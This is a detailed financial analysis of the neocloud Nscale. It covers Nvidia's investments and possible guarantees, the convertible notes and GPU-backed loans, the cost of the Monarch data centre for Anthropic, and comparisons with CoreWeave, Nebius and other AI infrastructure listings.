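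Nscale says in its prospectus that its GPU supply depends heavily on Nvidia, 杨 reported. Nvidia is also a shareholder, but Nscale wrote in the November amendment that Nvidia does not have to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", according to Dina.

EconoTimes reported that Nscale's take-or-pay contracts fix what customers pay for several years, so the price of the chips matters. The Anthropic project needs at least $30 billion. *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, cites an industry estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for the building, which implies about $5.5 billion for 460 MW. Much of the remaining $24 billion or so will probably go on Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia's part is $20 billion, a 10 per cent price rise would cost Nscale $2 billion, unless it has locked in its prices or can pass the increase on to Anthropic.

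Nvidia has an interest in supporting neoclouds because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are developing their own chips to reduce their dependence on it, which makes other large buyers more valuable. Nvidia has reportedly set up a team to help neoclouds find data-centre sites with available power. Nvidia's interest in supporting neoclouds gives Nscale some informal protection, but CoreWeave and others want the same chips and help.

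### A shareholder without votes

Nvidia took part in Nscale's Series B, the SAFE that followed and the Series C. According to 杨's account of the prospectus, Nvidia's stake is more than 5 per cent and comes from warrants that Nscale issued in the Series B. Five per cent of Nscale was worth $730 million at the private-round price of March 2026. The warrants may explain part of Nscale's fair-value losses.

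It is unclear how much Nvidia paid for its stake. GMT Eight's *Nscale Rises Rapidly to Prominence in AI Infrastructure* (2025) reported that Nvidia invested £500 million ($683 million) in equity just before the Series B. At that round's implied valuation of about $3.1 billion, $683 million would have bought 22 per cent of the company, more than twice the stake of Aker, which led the round. The £500 million was therefore more likely a maximum, or a commitment spread over several rounds.

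Rijo reported that Nvidia will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares after the IPO. It will gain or lose with the share price like other shareholders but have no vote on directors or takeovers. Nvidia may prefer this because it sells to Nscale's competitors, who would not want their supplier to control a rival. Large purchases of voting shares can also require a US merger filing, which non-voting shares generally avoid.

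### One financing, two payments from Nvidia

Published accounts of the September financing give several different totals. According to 杨, Nscale signed an agreement on 15 September to issue $2.1 billion of unsecured convertible notes to investors, plus $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia on 16 November, for a total of $3.1 billion. 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026) reported that by the time Nscale announced the financing on 25 September, the investors' part had grown to $2.36 billion, which Nscale had already received. Nvidia's $1 billion, still to come, brought the total to $3.36 billion.

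The "NVIDIA Sale" in the November amendment is almost certainly the outstanding $1 billion, because the amount, the expected date and the choice of notes or non-voting shares all match. EconoTimes described it as a "further" $1 billion, meaning in addition to the $2.36 billion, so the $3.36 billion already includes it.

Nvidia had nevertheless agreed to invest more than the September prospectus showed. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia's share of the financing was $2 billion, twice what Nscale had first disclosed. The other $1 billion must be in the $2.36 billion that arrived in September. This fits *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026), which lists Nvidia among the round's investors and also mentions its later payment.

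| Investor | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, in the main round | About $1 billion | Received in September |
| Third Point and others | About $1.36 billion | Received in September |
| Nvidia, in the "NVIDIA Sale" | $1 billion | Due around 16 November |
| **Total** | **$3.36 billion** | |

Nvidia agreed to provide the full $2 billion that Nscale had sought from it, about 60 per cent of a round that Third Point officially led. The round fell $140 million short of its $3.5 billion target, entirely because the other investors put in less than Nscale had sought. They still contributed $1.36 billion, but they were a little less enthusiastic than the total suggested.

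Neither Nvidia nor Nscale appears to have announced by early December that the November sale had closed, though Nvidia had signed an agreement and nothing suggests that it refused to pay. The $1 billion payment equals more than a quarter of the cash Nscale held at the end of September. If the sale closed on time, Nvidia presumably received notes, because Nscale had not yet listed.

### How the notes turn into shares

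When Nscale completes its listing, the notes will convert into non-voting shares for Nvidia and ordinary shares for other investors, at a discount to the IPO price. Stanciuc reported a double-digit percentage discount that adjusts up to a valuation of $30 billion, above which the conversion price stops rising. In a similar deal that month, Nvidia bought shares in SB Energy at 90 per cent of its IPO price.

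If the discount is 15 per cent, Nvidia's $2 billion would convert into shares worth about $2.35 billion at the IPO price, for any valuation up to $30 billion. At the reported target of $35 billion, Nvidia would still convert as if Nscale were worth $25.5 billion, receiving shares worth about $2.75 billion. Stanciuc wrote that nobody had explained whom the gap between $30 billion and $35 billion favours. On this arithmetic, it favours the noteholders at the expense of the other shareholders.

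A low IPO price would also leave the existing shareholders with a smaller part of a less valuable company, because the noteholders would receive more shares to make up for the lower price. With the same 15 per cent discount, Nvidia's notes would become nearly 8 per cent of a company valued at $30 billion, but nearly 16 per cent of one valued at $15 billion.

The notes remain a debt until the listing. They are unsecured, so if Nscale failed, lenders with a claim on its GPUs would be repaid from those first, and Nvidia and the other noteholders would share what was left. Nvidia is taking considerable risk as a lender, but it can more easily afford a loss because it also makes money on the chips.

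### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia buys the $10 million convertible note from Fenmark, an invented neocloud, while other lenders still provide the $40 million loan.

For every dollar that Nvidia puts in, Fenmark borrows $4 from other lenders and buys $5 of equipment. Nvidia records its dollar as an investment, so the payment does not reduce its profit. It then sells chips for the equipment, usually through a server maker such as Dell, and books revenue when it delivers them. If Nvidia receives $4 of the $5 and keeps 70 cents of each dollar after production costs, it makes $2.80.

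The customer then pays Fenmark $2 a year in rent for five years. Fenmark pays about $1.06 of that to the lenders each year, leaving 94 cents for electricity, the building, staff and everything else. If the customer stops paying after a year, the lenders may lose much of their $4. Nvidia could lose its entire $1 investment and still be $1.80 ahead, before its other costs.

Nscale doesn't have to spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. It can spend it on land or salaries, though that leaves more of its other money for chips. Outside lenders also pay for many of the GPUs. Nscale announced that PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the $1.4 billion loan in February, and it says the roughly $3 billion of loans that closed in August will mainly pay for GPUs and related equipment.

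### Does Nvidia's money inflate demand?

Critics object to this kind of vendor financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to its own customers. Part of Nvidia's sales may then depend on Nvidia's own money, which can make demand for AI chips look stronger than it is. Nvidia's involvement may also encourage other investors to back a neocloud, even though Nvidia's main interest is in selling it chips. In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young telecoms companies that bought their equipment, and took large losses when many of those customers failed.

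The usual defence is that Nvidia's investments are small compared with the orders, and that independent customers ultimately pay for the computing. Nvidia can afford the $2 billion it has promised Nscale. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so the promised sum is less than three days' profit.

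The $2 billion is small beside Nscale's purchases only if future orders are included. At the $50,000 per GPU assumed earlier, the 25,000 GPUs running at the end of August cost about $1.25 billion, which is less than Nvidia's convertible financing alone. The $2 billion would be a tenth of a $20 billion hardware bill for Anthropic's building, but Nscale has not yet raised the money for that building, so this part of the defence relies on purchases it may never make.

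Customers have not yet paid for much of the hardware either. Nscale's revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2026 was about $360 million, less than a third of the estimated cost of those 25,000 GPUs. Investors and lenders have paid for most of the expansion, so the claim that customers pay in the end is still untested at Nscale.

The defence is strongest for Microsoft, which can pay without Nvidia's help. Anthropic is less independent of Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. But that sum is small compared with Anthropic's computing commitments, and Anthropic needs more capacity because people are using Claude.

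The demand for computing behind Nscale's two big contracts looks real. Nvidia's money has more effect on who meets that demand, and with whose chips, than on the demand itself. Anthropic buys chips from several suppliers, as 龙 noted, and without Nscale it might have rented more capacity that runs on chips from Nvidia's competitors. By helping Nscale, Nvidia keeps a large order for Vera Rubin that it could otherwise lose. The danger is that Nvidia supports more neoclouds than the rental market can sustain, in which case the lenders would bear much of the loss.

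Nvidia's exposure across the industry is much larger than its $2 billion at Nscale. Stanciuc valued Nvidia's shares in companies that buy its chips at around $99 billion, and 龙 reported about $170 billion of credit support and investments for neoclouds and other large customers. The two figures probably overlap. Even the smaller one exceeds Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, so the criticism is more serious for Nvidia's overall exposure than for its exposure to Nscale.

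### The guarantee Nscale does not yet have

By early December, no signed guarantee from Nvidia covering Nscale's leases, loans or unsold capacity had become public. Nvidia has given other companies this kind of help. In September 2025, for example, it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

In late October, Nvidia was discussing a "residual value guarantee" for Nscale, under which it would back the value of the 460 MW building at Monarch, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. Dina (2026) explained in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* that if Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take over the site and help find a buyer and a new tenant. Nvidia's earlier guarantees usually covered customers' leases or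 chip purchases instead, 龙 reported.

The guarantee would probably exceed $5 billion and let Nscale borrow for the building with an investment-grade rating, according to 龙. That would help Nscale meet Anthropic's financing deadline, but Nscale would still have to finance most of the $30 billion, including the chips. The guarantee would also weaken the argument that Nvidia's support is small. Combined with the $2 billion of convertible financing, it would leave Nvidia with more than $7 billion at risk, equal to over a third of a $20 billion chip order.

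Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amendment. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* described the Nscale deal as dependent on Nvidia continuing to invest at Huang's pace. Colette Kress, the finance chief and his interim successor, has been more cautious. In July, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). By August the planned guarantee had fallen below $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). Technopolis News reported that Kress cut it to the final $105 billion.

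Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia was scrutinizing which companies to help finance. She also said the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and computing equipment purchases are under way, Technopolis News reported. The same condition would be awkward for Nscale, which wants a guarantee partly to obtain financing. Nvidia and the lenders could get around this by signing at the same time, but would have to do so before Anthropic's deadline.

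## What the data centres cost and how Nscale pays for them

Nscale needs at least $30 billion of new debt and equity to build Anthropic's data centre at Monarch, according to 东方财富网, though one press account puts the figure at $32 billion. Nscale had no binding commitments for the money when it filed in September. For 460 MW, $30 billion is about $65 million per megawatt. The $30 billion is two-thirds of the most Anthropic would pay over six years, and Nscale has to spend nearly all of it before receiving any rent. Data Centre Review gave a lower figure for Monarch of more than $20 billion in planned capital investment, which may leave out some of the chips or the interest during construction.

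Monarch's first building would cost almost six times as much as Nscale had spent in its whole history by the end of September. Nscale raised about $3.3 billion by selling shares between its seed round and March 2026. At the end of September it owed $5.5 billion and had $3.6 billion in cash, so it had spent roughly $5.2 billion of investors' and lenders' money on chips, buildings, acquisitions and losses. The $5.2 billion is a rough estimate, because part of the Series B was land and some customers may have paid in advance.

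Nscale also needs money for its other contracts. At the end of August, it had yet to deliver about 436,000 GPUs, of which about 155,000 were probably for Anthropic. At $50,000 each, the remaining 281,000 would cost about $14 billion. Nscale has already arranged loans for some of them, but it clearly needs well over $30 billion in total.

Leasing reduces Nscale's upfront costs. The company rents the Ward County site in Texas, which is to hold about 275 MW of computing. At the industry estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt, a building of that size would have cost it about $3.3 billion. Instead, it owes rent for years, which tenants normally have to pay even if the chips arrive late or the customer leaves. Companies usually report such rent separately from their loans, so it is probably in addition to the $5.5 billion of debt.

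### The loans so far

Nscale arranged five large loans and credit lines between February and August 2026.

| Announced | Borrowing | Maximum | Lenders or arrangers | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPU-backed loan | $1.4 billion | PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led | GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK |
| By July | Narvik loan | $790 million | ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin | The Narvik campus |
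| July | Revolving credit | $900 million | 12 banks | Anything in the wider expansion |
| August | Ward County loan | $1.85 billion | J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranged | GPUs, networking, storage and cooling in Texas |
| August | Madison loan | $1.2 billion | Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan arranged | GPUs, networking and refitting a site in North Carolina |

Together they allow Nscale to borrow about $6.1 billion. That is a ceiling, and Nscale had drawn much less by the autumn.

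Investment funds provided most of the February loan. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) also lists Stonepeak and Neuberger as lenders. Nscale announced that investors had offered more than it wanted to borrow, and that the loan would cover only part of its GPU purchases. Most of the money is for customers who have already signed, but some can go to "pipeline clusters", which suggests that the lenders accepted a little risk on customers who have not yet signed.

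The Narvik lenders are more traditional. Four are European banks and another is Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export-finance agency, according to The Next Web. A bank can assess a loan like this by looking at one campus, its power supply and its contract with Microsoft, without also having to assess Nscale's West Virginia project.

A revolving credit facility lets Nscale borrow, repay and borrow again, like an overdraft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*, treats the list of 12 banks as the main sign of Nscale's strength, since such a group normally lends to established companies. But the 12 include the three banks leading the IPO, which stood to earn fees from the listing as well as interest on the loan. Their willingness to lend is therefore weaker evidence of Nscale's strength than it would be if they had nothing else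 to gain.

The two August loans are senior and secured, so their lenders have a claim on specific assets and rank ahead of other creditors. Madison's loan is much larger relative to its site, at $30 million for each of its 40 MW, compared with less than $7 million per megawatt for Ward County. If each GPU uses about 3 kilowatts and costs about $50,000, Madison would run roughly 13,000 GPUs costing about $670 million. Its loan could pay for all of them and leave more than $500 million for refitting the site. Ward County's 275 MW would run roughly 92,000 GPUs costing $4.6 billion, so its $1.85 billion loan would cover about 40 per cent of them.

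Customers may be paying for part of the rest. According to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), Nscale funds its data halls with customer prepayments and delayed-draw loans. Prepayments are a cheap source of funding for Nscale, and Microsoft can easily afford them. But the customer normally deducts them from later bills, which leaves less rent for repaying lenders once the site is running.

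Nscale has not disclosed the interest rate on the revolving credit, Stanciuc reported, and its announcements of the February and August loans give no rates either. Investment-grade ratings should have kept the August loans fairly cheap. The February lenders probably charged more, because private credit funds usually charge more than banks.

### How Nscale draws and repays a GPU-backed loan

Suppose Fenmark, the invented neocloud, takes out one of these loans, borrowing $40 million at 10 per cent towards $50 million of chips. Its customer will pay $20 million a year for five years. Fenmark installs the cluster in four equal blocks, three months apart.

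1. Fenmark sets up a separate company that will own the chips and receive the customer's payments. If Fenmark defaults, the lender can take over this company without having to untangle the rest of the business.
2. For the first block, Fenmark puts in $2.5 million of its own money and draws $10 million from the lender. The lender pays only after checking that the customer contract is still in force and the hardware is on its way.
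3. Three months later the customer accepts the block and starts paying rent on it. Fenmark draws the next $10 million and repeats the process.
4. Once all four blocks are running, the $20 million a year goes into an account that the lender controls. It pays about $5 million of running costs first, then the $10.6 million loan instalment. Fenmark gets the remaining $4.4 million.

Borrowing the money in stages reduces Fenmark's interest bill. Each $10 million block costs $250,000 in interest during the three months before its chips earn anything, or $1 million for all four blocks. If Fenmark had drawn the full $40 million on the first day, it would have paid $2.5 million in interest on chips that were not yet earning. Lenders usually charge a fee on money they have committed but not yet lent, but at 1 per cent a year that would cost Fenmark only $150,000.

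Nscale's loans follow the same pattern. City AM reported that Nscale can draw the February loan as it deploys hardware. According to Nscale, the borrower on the Texas loan is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, a special-purpose vehicle, which is a separate company set up for a single project. A separate borrower can protect Nscale's other sites if the Texas project fails. It also gives the Texas lenders first claim on the rent from the Texas site. Nscale's shareholders and the parent company's unsecured lenders get what is left.

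### When a site is late

The effect of a delay depends on when it happens. If Fenmark's building is delayed before any chips arrive, the company draws nothing from the loan and owes the lender little more than the fee. But it may still have to pay for chips it has ordered, and without the loan it would have to use its own cash.

A delay after the chips arrive is much more expensive. Suppose the fourth block opens a year late but the loan instalments start on a fixed date. The other three blocks bring in $15 million. After $3.75 million of running costs and the $10.6 million instalment, Fenmark has only $650,000 left. If two blocks are late, it is about $3.1 million short and must put in more cash or ask the lender for more time. The lender might agree in return for a higher rate, or declare a default.

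The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* warned that Nscale could also owe penalties for a delay at Loughton if it had promised capacity by a particular date. The GPUs for that site were due in the first quarter of 2027. Nscale could reduce its losses from a delay by sending them to another site, if it has one with enough power and a customer willing to take them.

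### When the chips lose value

A drop in the resale price of GPUs does not directly affect Fenmark while its customer keeps paying, because the rent is fixed. It matters if the customer leaves and the lender has to sell the chips.

Suppose the chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year. After two years Fenmark still owes $26.2 million, but the chips, which cost $50 million, would sell for $24.5 million. The lender would lose nearly $2 million, plus the cost of the sale. If a new generation of chips pushes the yearly fall to 40 per cent, the old ones would be worth $18 million and the shortfall would grow to about $8 million. Fenmark could try to rent the old chips to a new customer instead, but the new generation would push down the rent.

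This is why lenders want GPU loans repaid within the customer's contract. It is also a concern for Nscale, because most of its active chips are Blackwells, according to Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks*, and its newer orders are mainly for the next generation, Rubin. A Blackwell cluster with four years of rent still due from Microsoft is still good security for a loan, but it would be worth much less without a customer.

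### Cash and debt at the end of September

Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash and $5.52 billion of debt on 30 September, EconoTimes reported, citing unaudited estimates in the November amendment. Its debt was $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June, according to Dina, so it grew about fortyfold in the three months to September.

The June figure is surprisingly low, since Nscale had signed the $1.4 billion GPU loan in February and started up clusters in Portugal and Norway during the spring. Nscale must have drawn very little of the loan by then, so it must have paid for those clusters mostly with shareholders' money or customers' prepayments.

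The September total almost certainly includes the $2.36 billion of convertible notes that Nscale had just issued. If so, Nscale had drawn about $3.2 billion from its loans and credit line, roughly half of what was available. Otherwise, it would have drawn about 90 per cent of its borrowing limit, including most of two large loans that had closed only a month earlier, which seems unlikely because those loans pay out as hardware arrives.

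At 8 per cent, $3.2 billion of loans would cost Nscale about $250 million a year in interest, more than a third of its annualised third-quarter revenue. The interest should become easier to pay as Nscale starts renting out the new chips. But Nscale will also draw more of the loans as it installs the rest of the hardware, so the interest will keep growing for some time.

Nscale cannot use all of this borrowing for Monarch, because the Texas loan is for equipment in Texas and the Norwegian loan is for Narvik. For Monarch it has its cash, the further $1 billion that Nvidia was due to pay in November, and whatever remains of the $900 million credit line. Even if the credit line were untouched and Nscale spent nothing at its other sites, these would total about $5.5 billion, or 18 per cent of the $30 billion.

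### The November statement

Nscale had earlier said that its existing resources would last at least 12 months. In November it replaced this with a statement that it would need additional funding in 2027, 东方财富网 reported. In the amended prospectus, Nscale similarly warns that it "will require additional capital" to run and expand its business, according to Dina.

Nscale's present business is not about to use up its $3.58 billion in cash, although the change looks alarming on its own, especially as the company had received $2.36 billion from its noteholders in September. Operating costs in the third quarter were about $512 million, including depreciation, which uses no cash. At that rate, the cash would last seven quarters even if customers paid nothing.

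The more likely reason for the change is construction. The twelve months from November 2026 end in late 2027, when Nscale will have to be well into building Monarch for the site to open in the first half of 2028. It will have to pay for generators and foundations, and probably put down deposits on chips. Nscale could save cash by building more slowly, but Anthropic could then terminate the contract because of the delay.

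Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has already slowed hiring to save money and intends to keep the restriction until the IPO is complete, 东方财富网 reported, citing people familiar with the matter. This can help with day-to-day costs but makes almost no difference to Monarch. If Nscale hired 500 fewer people at $300,000 each, it would save $150 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of $30 billion.

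Payne reportedly thinks Nscale could stay private, and its fundraising in 2026 gives that view some support. Between February and November, Nscale arranged about $11 billion without a stock-market listing: nearly $1.6 billion of new money in the Series C, $3.36 billion of convertible notes and $6.1 billion of loans. Large private funds clearly want to invest in AI infrastructure, and some would accept a long wait before they could sell.

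But Nscale would have to repeat that almost three times over for Monarch alone. Its convertible notes also count as debt until it lists, which makes it harder to borrow more. Staying private looks possible for a while, perhaps through 2027 if Nvidia or another large investor helps, but it seems a poor long-term plan for a company that wants to build several campuses at once.

### Can Anthropic's payments cover the cost?

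Nscale's illustration of about $18 billion in yearly revenue also included $13.6 billion of adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), Channel Insider reported. This measure leaves out the cost of borrowing and the falling value of the chips, which are likely to be a neocloud's two largest expenses. The illustration implies that running costs would take about a quarter of revenue, which is a starting point for estimating whether Monarch can pay for itself.

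At the maximum of $44.6 billion over six years, Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year. The rest of the example relies on assumptions:

- **Capital:** Nscale spends $30 billion, all of it borrowed at a single interest rate, and the whole cluster opens on time.
- **Interest:** the rate is either 7 per cent, which a well-rated project might pay, or 10 per cent, which is closer to what a young company might pay without such a rating.
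- **Electricity:** the computers use 460 MW and the cooling adds a quarter, for a total of 575 MW around the clock. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $0.3 billion a year.
- **Other running costs:** staff, repairs, insurance and so on cost $1.6 billion a year. Together with electricity, this comes to about a quarter of revenue.
- **Ageing:** the building costs $5.5 billion and keeps 70 per cent of its value after six years. Everything else costs $24.5 billion and keeps 10 per cent. That leaves assets worth $6.3 billion.

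| $ billion | At 7 per cent | At 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly payments | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Yearly running costs, including electricity | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| **Left each year for lenders** | **5.5** | **5.5** |
| Yearly instalment that would clear $30 billion in six years | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Debt left after six years | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Value of the assets by then | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| **Surplus or shortfall** | **0.6** | **−4.4** |

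On these assumptions, the contract does not repay the whole $30 billion at either interest rate. At 7 per cent, Nscale would make a small profit if it could sell or refinance the campus for $6.3 billion at the end. At 10 per cent, it would lose $4.4 billion. It would break even at about 7.4 per cent. That leaves very little for shareholders, who normally expect a much higher return than lenders because they are repaid last.

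The result depends heavily on running costs, which may be lower at Monarch than Nscale's estimate of a quarter. That estimate covers all its sites, including leased ones, and at Monarch it would pay no landlord for the building. If running costs were $1 billion a year instead of $1.9 billion, the contract would clear the debt at 7 per cent, and Nscale would finish about $2.5 billion ahead even at 10 per cent. The example may also undervalue the equipment, because it treats the gas generators as if they aged as quickly as the chips. Some of the $30 billion may go on roads, pipelines and power equipment that the campus's later buildings will share.

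Other omissions make the project look better than it is. The table ignores tax and the reductions in Anthropic's payments for missing chips or downtime. It also assumes that rent starts as soon as Nscale has spent the money. If Nscale had spent the full $30 billion and the cluster then opened a year late, Nscale would owe an extra $2.1 billion in interest at 7 per cent. At 10 per cent it would owe an extra $3 billion, most of the cash it had in September.

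So the contract could be worth having, but the margin is so thin that whether Nscale makes money depends on the interest rate. A guarantee from Nvidia, or anything else that brought the rate down from 10 to 7 per cent, would save Nscale about $5 billion over the six years. A second contract at Monarch could also help if the new building used power lines and pipelines that Nscale had already paid for.

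### What a $3 billion listing would change

PYMNTS reported that Nscale hoped to raise $3 billion, a tenth of the money needed for Monarch's first building. Nscale would also need some of the $3 billion for its other sites, so it would probably cover less than a tenth.

The IPO money could still matter more than its size suggests, because lenders rarely pay for an entire project and want shareholders to take the first losses. If lenders covered 80 per cent of Monarch, as Fenmark's lender does for its chips, Nscale would have to provide $6 billion. The $3 billion from the IPO would supply half of that, and each dollar would let Nscale borrow another four. In a more cautious market, lenders might cover only 70 per cent. Nscale would then have to provide $9 billion, and the IPO would supply only a third of it.

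A listing would also turn Nscale's convertible notes into shares. If the September debt total of $5.5 billion includes the $2.36 billion of notes, conversion would cut it to about $3.2 billion without any repayment, so Nscale would owe less when it asked for the Monarch loans.

People familiar with the plans also said an IPO would open up more kinds of debt to Nscale, 东方财富网 reported. They did not explain how, but there are good reasons to believe them. A listed company publishes its results every quarter, which makes it easier for bond investors to follow. They can also use its share price to judge the value of the equity that would absorb losses before their bonds did. If a project runs over budget, a listed company can sell more shares within days, while a private one may spend months negotiating a new round. Lenders are more willing to fund a $30 billion project when they can see where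 another few billion might come from.

These benefits depend on the shares doing reasonably well. If the price fell sharply after the listing, Nscale would have to sell more of the company to raise each new billion, and lenders might take the fall as a warning.

Being listed does not guarantee easy borrowing either. Nebius already trades in New York, but in October it took a $3.5 billion loan from Citi that it must repay within 364 days, according to Second Order by TKN. The interest margin rises every 90 days, which gives Nebius a strong reason to replace the loan quickly. Longer-term money was hard to find because investors in riskier corporate bonds were waiting until after the US midterm elections to buy more. Such a short loan would suit Monarch badly, since the campus will not earn rent until 2028.

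## AI infrastructure listings in 2026 and the dispute over a bubble

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, listed on Nasdaq in March 2025. It had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each but sold 37.5 million at $40, raising about $1.5 billion. The shares closed their first day at $40 and had more than quadrupled by June.

CoreWeave's shares have since lost much of that gain. In late September 2026 the company was worth $48.3 billion, or about $87 a share, based on the average share count implied by its latest results. The shares then fell 40 to 50 per cent in about a month, which suggests a price of roughly $43 to $52 in early November. Investors who bought at the IPO were probably still slightly ahead, while those who bought at the peak had lost about three-quarters of their money.

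Fermi, which is developing a power and data-centre campus near Amarillo, Texas, listed in October 2025 with no revenue. It sold shares at $21, and they closed the first day at $32.53. In December a prospective first tenant cancelled an agreement to contribute up to $150 million towards construction. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *FRMI Archives*, the shares had fallen to $7.60 by 13 August 2026, 64 per cent below the offer price.

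That day Bleeker (2026) reported in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* that Fermi had found its first big customer but was running down its cash. The customer is probably TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips and has signed a $6.5 billion lease at Fermi's campus. Second Order by TKN reported that TensorWave's building there still had no construction money in late October. Nscale's Monarch campus has a similar problem, though Nscale signed Anthropic before trying to list.

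### Firmus calls off its IPO

Of the companies that tried to list in 2026, Firmus is the most like Nscale. The Australian company moved from bitcoin mining to AI, rents out Nvidia's GPUs and has Nvidia as a shareholder. On 9 October, three weeks after Nscale's public filing, Firmus cancelled a $5 billion IPO that would have been the second-largest in Australian history, according to trend.at's *Firmus sagt Börsengang in Australien ab* (2026).

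Firmus said it shelved its IPO because of volatile markets, but Australian coverage emphasized the price more. The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026) reported that investors had questioned the company's high valuation, and The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) described a gap between what private investors had paid and what public investors would accept. The price is the more convincing explanation, because the steep fall in neocloud shares had barely begun by 9 October.

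Firmus said it would look for private money instead. It needs the money soon because it must pay up to $550 million in advance by December for chips at its planned site in Batam, Indonesia, Second Order by TKN reported. The Australian markets regulator has also been talking to the bankers involved but has not opened a formal investigation, according to iTnews' *ASIC talking to bankers over failed Firmus IPO*.

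### Anthropic's IPO and the other listings

Anthropic, Nscale's largest customer by contract value, sold its IPO shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, and raised more than $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It was the largest IPO ever by initial proceeds. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 but had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

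The $81.3 billion makes Anthropic a safer customer for Nscale, since it is nearly twice the most Anthropic would pay at Monarch over six years. But Anthropic's contracts with Nscale, Fluidstack and SpaceX alone come to about $140 billion, so it still needs its revenue to keep growing.

SpaceX, which sells computing as well as rocket launches, had raised $85.7 billion in June, including extra shares that its banks sold after the offering. That is equivalent to more than half of the $161.4 billion that IPOs had raised by mid-September, so the IPO market's apparent strength when Nscale filed came mostly from one company.

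Smaller companies have reached the market by various routes. Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, moved its cloud business into Ekso Bionics, a listed maker of robotic exoskeletons, to form ChronoScale. According to Second Order by TKN, ChronoScale billed customers $41.5 million in the quarter to 31 August and spent $45.6 million providing the service, or about $1.10 for each dollar of revenue. Nscale, another young neocloud, also has direct costs that exceed its sales.

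Elice, which sells AI training courses and cloud computing, listed on South Korea's KOSDAQ exchange in October. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, listed in Hong Kong on 2 January, and its shares rose by about three-quarters on the first day. That gain is a poor guide to Nscale's prospects because Biren's investors were betting largely on China's effort to replace Nvidia.

### Companies that stayed private

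Crusoe, an American company that builds data centres and rents out GPUs, has grown much larger than Nscale without listing. In October 2025 it raised $1.38 billion at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Second Order by TKN reported that Crusoe has about 1 GW running against more than 6 GW under contract. It has therefore delivered roughly a sixth of what it has sold, compared with 4 per cent for Nscale at the end of August. Crusoe has also borrowed against its gas generators, which could be a useful precedent for Monarch.

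Together AI, which rents out GPUs and runs open AI models for customers, has raised $800 million by selling shares, while other investors pay separately for more than 500 MW of computing hardware. This lets the founders sell less of the company, but the investors who own the hardware will expect much of the income from it.

### Nscale beside CoreWeave and Nebius

| | Nscale | CoreWeave | Nebius |
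|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $167 million | $3.66 billion | $981 million |
| Signed contracts | $105.8 billion total contract value, 12 November | $132.5 billion backlog, 30 September | – |
| Debt, third-quarter results | $5.5 billion | About $46.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Running capacity | 55 MW, 31 August | More than 1.7 GW, third-quarter results | – |
| Market value | None; $14.6 billion private-round price, March 2026 | $48.3 billion, late September | $64.5 billion, late September |

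The figures for CoreWeave's revenue, backlog and debt come from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Those for its capacity and for Nebius's results come from Sirois (2026), *CoreWeave Has the Backlog Lead, Nebius Has the Leverage Edge*. Sirois puts CoreWeave's debt at $66.2 billion, which may include obligations such as leases that Dina's figure excludes.

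Nscale's total contract value is four-fifths of CoreWeave's backlog, but CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter was 22 times Nscale's. At third-quarter rates, CoreWeave would take about nine years to earn its backlog, while Nscale would take more than 150 years to earn its total contract value. Total contract value is a looser measure than backlog, but Nscale would still take more than 80 years to earn its $56.4 billion backlog.

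Nebius is closer to Nscale in size, particularly excluding about $325 million from a one-off deal. Its remaining revenue of roughly $656 million was still about four times Nscale's. Nebius has contracted for more than 4 GW of power, so much of its planned capacity is also still to come.

Nscale has less debt than CoreWeave or Nebius, but more relative to its revenue. It owes about eight times its annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with about four times for Nebius and about three for CoreWeave. Nscale's ratio will fall if its notes convert into shares and rise if it borrows for Monarch.

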